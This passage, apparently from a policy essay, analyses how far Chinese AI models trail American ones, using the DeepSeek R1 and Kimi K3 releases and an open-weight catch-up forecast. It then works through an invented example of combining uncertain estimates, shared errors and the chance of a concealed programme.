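The two-year estimate was useful to each person who gave it. Toner and colleagues wanted Congress to regulate AI without worrying that China would overtake the United States. Raimondo was asking Congress for more money for the office that enforces export controls, whose budget she compared to the cost of "a few fighter jets". A lead of a couple of years supported her request because it gave the office something to protect. Tsai blamed American chip restrictions, which had hurt Alibaba's cloud business, for holding Chinese companies back. Alibaba also owns the South China Morning Post, which published Le's article about his remarks.

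So a large gap suited an advocate of regulation, an official in charge of export controls and a businessman who wanted the controls lifted. People who opposed regulation had a reason to describe a small one. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the Senate that rules which slowed American companies could help China move faster, but he gave no figure that could be checked later. A speaker's interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show how much to correct an estimate, and it doesn't always show in which direction.

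### The DeepSeek R1 surprise

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and stock markets fell a week later. R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.4), released in September 2024, and the full o1 (142.3), released in December. The backward gap, counted from o1-mini's release, was about four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, also counted back to September 2024, and found a gap of 130 days.

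The scores of Chinese and American models had been converging for months before January 2025, though anyone who still believed in a two-year gap had good reason to be shocked. DeepSeek-V2 had matched GPT-4 in May 2024. In September, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed the first version of GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, by 129.3 to 128.5. DeepSeek released V3 in December, and SemiAnalysis later found it almost level with GPT-4o on an average of four benchmarks. Epoch published its index only in 2025, so nobody could look up its scores earlier, although many of the underlying benchmark results were public. The new development in January was that a Chinese laboratory had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within months, on a training budget that looked tiny.

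R1 could also have led an analyst into the opposite mistake of overestimating China's progress. Between November 2023 and January 2025, the best Chinese score rose by 22 points, or about 18 a year, while the best American score rose at about 14 a year. The American lead shrank from 8.5 points to three. At those rates China would have drawn level around September 2025, but that month Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 points, 4.7 behind GPT-5. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only ten points higher than R1 had 15 months earlier, a gain of eight points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, also finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release.

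In mid-2024, people commonly thought China was further behind in AI, and progressing more slowly, than it was. By January 2025 its level of capability was plain to see, and the remaining risk was assuming that its rate of progress would last.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The three American models were between one and seven weeks old.

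K3 also did well in outside tests. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 60 for the leading model. It came first in a web design ranking based on users' votes, and it beat Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking while being priced 40% lower. Axios wrote that America's commanding lead was "gone". Chow reported that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, which surprised many in Washington, and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk, who follows the US–China competition for a think tank, as saying "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on".

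Less favorable results followed within days. On FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published joint tests of K3's hacking ability. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and measures how far a model gets from triggering a flaw to taking control of the target. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

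| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Flaws exploited for full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average | 0 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 tries | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest | – |

K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in that area. It completed one attack, which means it could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network. It was still far behind the American models, which the institutes ran with their safeguards off. The Decoder saw the results as consistent with AISI's earlier finding that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking.

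The size of the general gap depended on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | Kimi K3's backward gap |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, July version (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, when the weights came out (Raschka) | 95 days |
| Epoch AI's index, preliminary score (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 months |

scaling01 trusts Epoch AI's index most, because 58% of the Intelligence Index's weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems. Moonshot's own list leans the same way: 24 of its 35 benchmarks test vision or agents, and none tests hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. These are reasonable objections to calling K3 the equal of Fable 5. But for a company choosing a cheap model to write web pages, the rankings that put K3 near the top were the relevant ones, and Axios was right about the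 pressure on American prices.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap was based on V4 Pro in April, and Epoch AI's separate scores were consistent with it. K3's preliminary score of 155.5 is 6.3 points above V4 Pro's. At the American pace of 14 points a year, that is 5.4 months of progress, which China made in 2.7 months. The gap should therefore have narrowed by about 2.7 months, from eight to a little over five, which is close to what scaling01 found. The general view of six to 12 months was accurate until 15 July and slightly too high on 16 July. The mistake was to treat a measurement of one model as a lasting estimate of China's position. People who concluded that the American lead had vanished made a larger error, at least by Epoch AI's index. The interval around K3's score, 153.9 to 158.2, spans almost four months of progress, so neither a three-month gap nor a six-month one can be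 excluded.

Moonshot had reason to welcome the headlines because it was planning to list its shares in Hong Kong, as DW reported that month. It launched the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) covered allegations about paid influencers alongside the test results. American laboratories that were preparing to sell shares had the opposite interest. Independent test scores offer some protection against both interests, if the reader checks which version of a test produced them. Artificial Analysis had changed its index by October, and K3 scored 44 on the new version, according to *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026). K3.1 Pro scored 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Comparing that with K3's July score of 57 would suggest that Moonshot's models had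 got worse, although the new one was 11 points better on the same version.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on the Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after Dborin made the plot. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) gave that date in its headline as the day a frontier open model would appear.

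On 3 December Raschka published a comparison in which the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points on the Progress Index and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. A closed model had first reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. On the Intelligence Index, which the forecast used, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The forecast line was off by about three months of capability.

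Dborin had not believed it either. The same article repeats the calculation for 18 benchmarks, and the average gap across them was flat at just under five months. Most of the apparent catching up came from programming, where the gap had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the gap had grown moderately. The programming gap had little room left to shrink when the trend line was drawn, so programming could contribute little more to the trend.

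The measured trend depends as much on the starting point as on the benchmark. Raschka's gaps on the day the weights came out were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. By K3.1 Pro's release, the gap had halved since R1 but barely changed since Llama 3.1. It then grew from 64 days on 4 November to 93 on 3 December. EconoTimes mistook the 93 days for the time K3.1 Pro had needed to catch up, and took it as a sign that the gap was narrowing.

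The best American open-weight model that week, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost three months further back than K3.1 Pro.

scaling01's forecasts from July differ just as much by index. Trends on the Intelligence Index had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, while trends on Epoch AI's index had them never catching up. One forecast is nearly due. It has Moonshot matching Claude Mythos Preview, at an estimated 161 points on Epoch AI's index, on 23 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 7 November to 22 February. K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, already beats Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 only a point below Mythos Preview. That would make Moonshot two months early. But the Progress Index also gave K3 a shorter gap than Epoch AI's index did, so K3.1 Pro's score on Epoch AI's index is the one that will settle the forecast.

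## A worked estimate and the assumptions behind it

An analyst advising a government usually has several estimates of a rival's AI capabilities, and they rarely agree. One may come from tests of released models, another from chip counts and a third from an informant. Combining them takes a few lines of arithmetic, but the reliability of the result depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

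### Combining three estimates

Suppose the analyst wants to know how many months the best model inside a Chinese laboratory is behind the best one inside any American laboratory. The numbers in this example are invented. Each estimate has a standard error, the typical size of its mistake. If mistakes follow a bell curve, the truth lies within one standard error of the estimate about two times in three.

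The usual method weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 ÷ (standard error)².

| Source | Gap in months | Standard error | Precision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released models, adjusted for release delays | 7 | 3 | 0.111 | 72% |
| Compute | 12 | 8 | 0.016 | 10% |
| Secret source | 3 | 6 | 0.028 | 18% |
| Combined | 6.8 | 2.5 | 0.155 | 100% |

The combined gap is 0.72 × 7 + 0.10 × 12 + 0.18 × 3 = 6.8 months, and its standard error is 1 ÷ √0.155 = 2.5 months. The released models alone would give a standard error of 3 months, so the chip count and the informant together reduce it by only half a month.

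### Errors that all three estimates share

This calculation treats the three errors as independent, which they probably aren't, because all three estimates compare the rival with the same American timeline. If the analyst has the American dates wrong by three months, all three gaps are wrong by three months in the same direction, and averaging can't remove that. Adding a shared error of 3 months raises the standard error to √(2.5² + 3²) = 3.9. The 90% range for the true gap widens from about 3–11 months to 0–13 months.

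An error of that size is plausible. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, so an analyst whose sources all used public scores could be wrong by more than three months.

If the analyst adds the shared error to each estimate's own error and then combines them as before, the standard error comes out at 3.3. This is too low, because the formula still treats the shared error as if it partly cancels.

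Overlapping sources add much less than their number suggests. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* equally accurate estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent estimates:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are only as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above two. Analysts can cause this correlation by reading each other's work. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who see some of their colleagues' forecasts before reporting their own. An analyst who starts from CAISI's figure of eight months will partly repeat CAISI's error.

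Weighting estimates by precision can give a worse result than using the best single estimator. *Governed Human-AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty* (2026) tested a similar rule on simulated estimators. When their errors were independent, the weighted average had a 42% smaller error than the best single estimator. The advantage fell to 4% at a correlation of 0.6, and at 0.8 the average was 5% worse. Weights that allow for shared errors did better, but *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) points out that an analyst has to estimate those errors from past cases. There are few such cases in AI.

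### A year without new evidence

The gap also changes after the analyst estimates it. Suppose it drifts at random with a variance of one squared month per month, so that it typically moves by one month in a month and by √12 ≈ 3.5 months in a year. The analyst adds this variance to the variance of the estimate, as a Kalman filter does between readings. Ignoring the shared error, the standard error grows from 2.5 months to √(2.5² + 12) ≈ 4.3 months after a year without new evidence and to √(2.5² + 36) = 6.5 months after three years.

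The invented rate of drift roughly matches the measured one. Epoch AI's figures for the Chinese gap varied by ten months between 2023 and late 2025, and a gap drifting at the invented rate would on average cover a range of 9.6 months in three years. The true drift may have been slower, because some of the measured movement came from errors in the scores.

If the gap instead tends to return to a usual level, for example because followers copy the leader's methods, uncertainty levels off over time. If a tenth of the distance to that level closed each month, the standard error after a year would be only 2.3. But the analyst would have to know the usual level, and three years of data are not much to estimate it from.

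One good test restores most of the lost precision. Suppose the rival releases a model after a year, and testing it gives a gap of 5 months with a standard error of 3. The old estimate gets a weight of 33% and the new one 67%, so the combined gap is 5.6 months and the standard error is back to 2.5. If the new test relies on the same faulty American dates, the total standard error is back to 3.9.

### A secret project that none of the sources covers

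We can now add a 5% chance that the rival has a secret project elsewhere that none of the three sources would detect. That project would be six months ahead of the best American model, with a standard error of 3 months. The average gap becomes 0.95 × 6.8 − 0.05 × 6 = 6.2 months, only slightly below the earlier estimate, but the chance that the rival is far more advanced than estimated rises much more.

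| | No secret project considered | 5% chance of a secret project | One bell curve with the same average and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 6.8 months | 6.2 months | 6.2 months |
| Chance that the rival is ahead | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| Chance that it is six months or more ahead | 0.06% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

If the project doesn't exist, the best estimate is still 6.8, and if it does, America is six months behind, so the average of 6.2 describes neither situation. Widening the error around a single average doesn't fix this, because the last column still understates the worst case by a factor of more than four. Testing more released models would narrow the ordinary estimate but wouldn't change the 5%. The analyst should therefore report both the gap if there is no secret project and the chance that there is one.

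The 5% is a guess, but zero would be hard to justify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how countries could enforce an AI treaty, concludes that a determined state might hide a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speeds that training runs usually achieve, 100,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, four times Epoch AI's rough estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence (quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*). This estimate assumes that China would start a year before signing a treaty, and the project describes its uncertainty about such efforts as substantial.

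### The argument for trusting the estimate

The standard error of 3.9 is only meaningful if the method behind it works. The argument that it does needs five premises:

1. A capability leaves traces before outsiders can test it.
2. The link between the traces and the capability is stable.
3. The truth eventually comes out, so analysts can correct the method.
4. There are enough past cases to fit the method.
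5. The rival does not manipulate the traces.

### Capability leaves earlier traces

Laboratories already withhold papers, and they may soon need fewer people who could leak. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI workforces could make large engineering projects much easier to keep secret. If AI models did most of the research, an analyst would have fewer job adverts, missing professors and disgruntled engineers to notice.

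But AI workers need chips, and chips need power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, are also easy to spot from space because they need cooling towers or large chiller plants. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a building of 2,000 square metres would stand out. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

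So big projects do leave traces unless someone works hard to hide them, but only traces of inputs.

### The link from traces to capability is stable

Alibaba's Qwen3 shows how quickly capability can change without a change in training compute. On Epoch AI's index, the April 2025 version of its 235-billion-parameter model scores 139.4, and the July version scores 145.3. Epoch AI estimates the same training compute for both. The gain equals about five months of progress at the frontier, and an analyst counting chips would have missed it.

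The problem may get worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if algorithms improve at the fastest rate current estimates allow, developers could reach the same capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Closed laboratories could also pull ahead of open ones by training directly on feedback from their users, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). Outsiders would see little of this progress until the scores changed.

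An analyst can reply that the link only has to hold until the next release, when it can be estimated again. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a relation that is five months old is wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest training runs grow by that much in about three months, and the error is much smaller than the standard error of the compute estimate in the example, a factor of eight. Gradual change is therefore manageable, but a sudden new method isn't. Google Flu Trends had a similar problem when Google's search engine changed. The analyst will usually discover a new method from a release that the model failed to predict.

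### The truth eventually comes out

The best models may never be released. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US commission on China that if Beijing wants to know what Anthropic's Mythos can do, "they have to steal it". The America First Policy Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the world's best AI capabilities are in undisclosed models that only company staff can use, and wants companies to disclose such models at any stage of development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests assessing secret models through cyber espionage, informants and interviews, but says this is harder than assessing models in public use.

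Commercial laboratories release a great deal because they have to earn money. Each release shows the minimum capability the developer had some weeks earlier.

The correction is biased, however. Suppose a laboratory releases nine models out of ten and keeps the best one for its own research. An analyst could estimate all nine perfectly and still be badly wrong about the tenth. Only disclosure, a leak or a spy would reveal the mistake.

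### There are enough past cases

By July 2026, CAISI had assessed Chinese models at least five times in under a year. The lead on Epoch AI's index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. GDPNow, by contrast, has estimates for about 60 quarters. The table shows what such numbers mean for an analyst whose past errors have typically been 3 months, assuming the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

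| Past cases | 90% range for the method's true typical error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 to 7.1 months |
| 17 | 2.3 to 4.3 months |
| 60 | 2.6 to 3.5 months |

With five cases, the analyst can't tell an excellent method from a nearly useless one.

Using every benchmark separately gives more cases. *How far behind are open models?* records a data point each time an open model first passes a score that a closed model had passed earlier, which gives about 110 points from 17 benchmarks. But many of these points come from the same few models. For example, DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months before, so those points repeat a single event. By the formula for overlapping sources, 110 points with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about five independent ones. The first model to pass a score is also often a lucky one, which favours whichever side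 has had more models tested.

Older cases help less than they seem to, because reasoning models changed the link between compute and scores in late 2024. Including those cases fits the method to conditions that no longer exist, but there are too few cases without them.

### The rival does not manipulate the traces

Companies commonly manipulate the evidence, if choosing flattering benchmarks counts. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made V4 Pro look about six months closer to the frontier, which is twice the standard error of the most precise source in the example. Publishing a nowcasting method would make the problem worse, because a rival would know which numbers to improve.

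The best defence is to measure something that is hard to fake, as CAISI does with its private questions. A developer can prepare for questions it has never seen only by building a better model. A commercial developer would lose customers by looking weak, so the bias probably makes its models look too good, and the analyst can correct for that.

A secret government project has no customers to lose and would gain from looking weak or staying hidden, so the same correction would make the estimate worse.

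### Which premises survive

| Premise | Open developer | Concealed programme |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier traces | Mostly holds | Holds only for large, poorly hidden sites |
| Stable link | Holds between releases, unless methods change suddenly | Unknown, because nobody can check it |
| Truth comes out | Holds for released models | Fails, or takes years |
| Enough past cases | Barely holds | Fails |
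| No manipulation | Fails, but independent tests can correct for it | Fails |

The argument depends most on the rival's true capabilities being measured later. Without those measurements, the analyst can't fit the method to past cases, notice that the link has changed, or catch the rival faking evidence. Applying the link found among open developers to a hidden programme is the same kind of guess that misled American analysts about Soviet bombers. Analysts can still use chip counts and satellite images to set an upper limit on a hidden programme's size, but that evidence can't justify an estimated gap of 6.8 months or any standard error for it.

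Closed American laboratories fall in between, because a Chinese analyst can check estimates only of the models they sell.

### Making the estimate scorable

"China is about two years behind" is too vague to score, because it names neither a date nor a test. A scorable version of the worked example would read: "On 5 December 2026, the best model inside this laboratory is 2 to 12 months behind the best model inside any American laboratory, with 80% confidence." It also needs a few rules, which the analyst should write down on the same day:

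- **The test.** The rules should name the index, its version and the way of converting scores into months, since each of these can change the result.
- **The event that settles it.** This could be a later release together with a statement from each developer of when its model was first in use.
- **What happens if the test can't run in full.** UK AISI and CAISI faced this problem with Kimi K3.
- **A deadline.** If nothing has settled the question by then, the analyst records the estimate as unresolved. A record that leaves out unresolved estimates would hide the hardest cases.

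Statisticians score a range by adding its width to a penalty for missing the truth. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the range and the truth, and lower scores are better. The range of 2 to 12 months comes from the standard error of 3.9. An analyst who ignored the shared error would have given about 4 to 10 months. If the true gap is 7 months, the wide range scores 10 and the narrow one 6. If it is 13 months, the wide range scores 10 + 10 × 1 = 20 and the narrow one 6 + 10 × 3 = 36. Over many estimates, this scoring rule rewards analysts for stating their real uncertainty.

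The final answer can take years to arrive, and the experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted about AI forecasting research ranked validating partly unresolved forecasts among their highest priorities. An analyst can get an earlier check by also estimating things that will become known sooner, such as the next model's release month, its size and its score on a named test. If those estimates turn out badly, that is an early sign that the estimate of the internal gap may be wrong too, though good results don't prove it right.

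The date also matters if an AI model helps make the estimate, because a model tested on past questions may have been trained on the answers. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids this by testing models on economic figures that no agency has published yet.

The 5% chance of a secret project is the hardest number to score, since a project that stays hidden looks the same as no project. But analysts can test their search methods on sites they already know exist. Koopmanschap and Barten describe such a test of software that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four sites below that size. The owners of those sites were not trying to hide them, so a fair test of the search for a secret project would have to include sites that were deliberately hidden.
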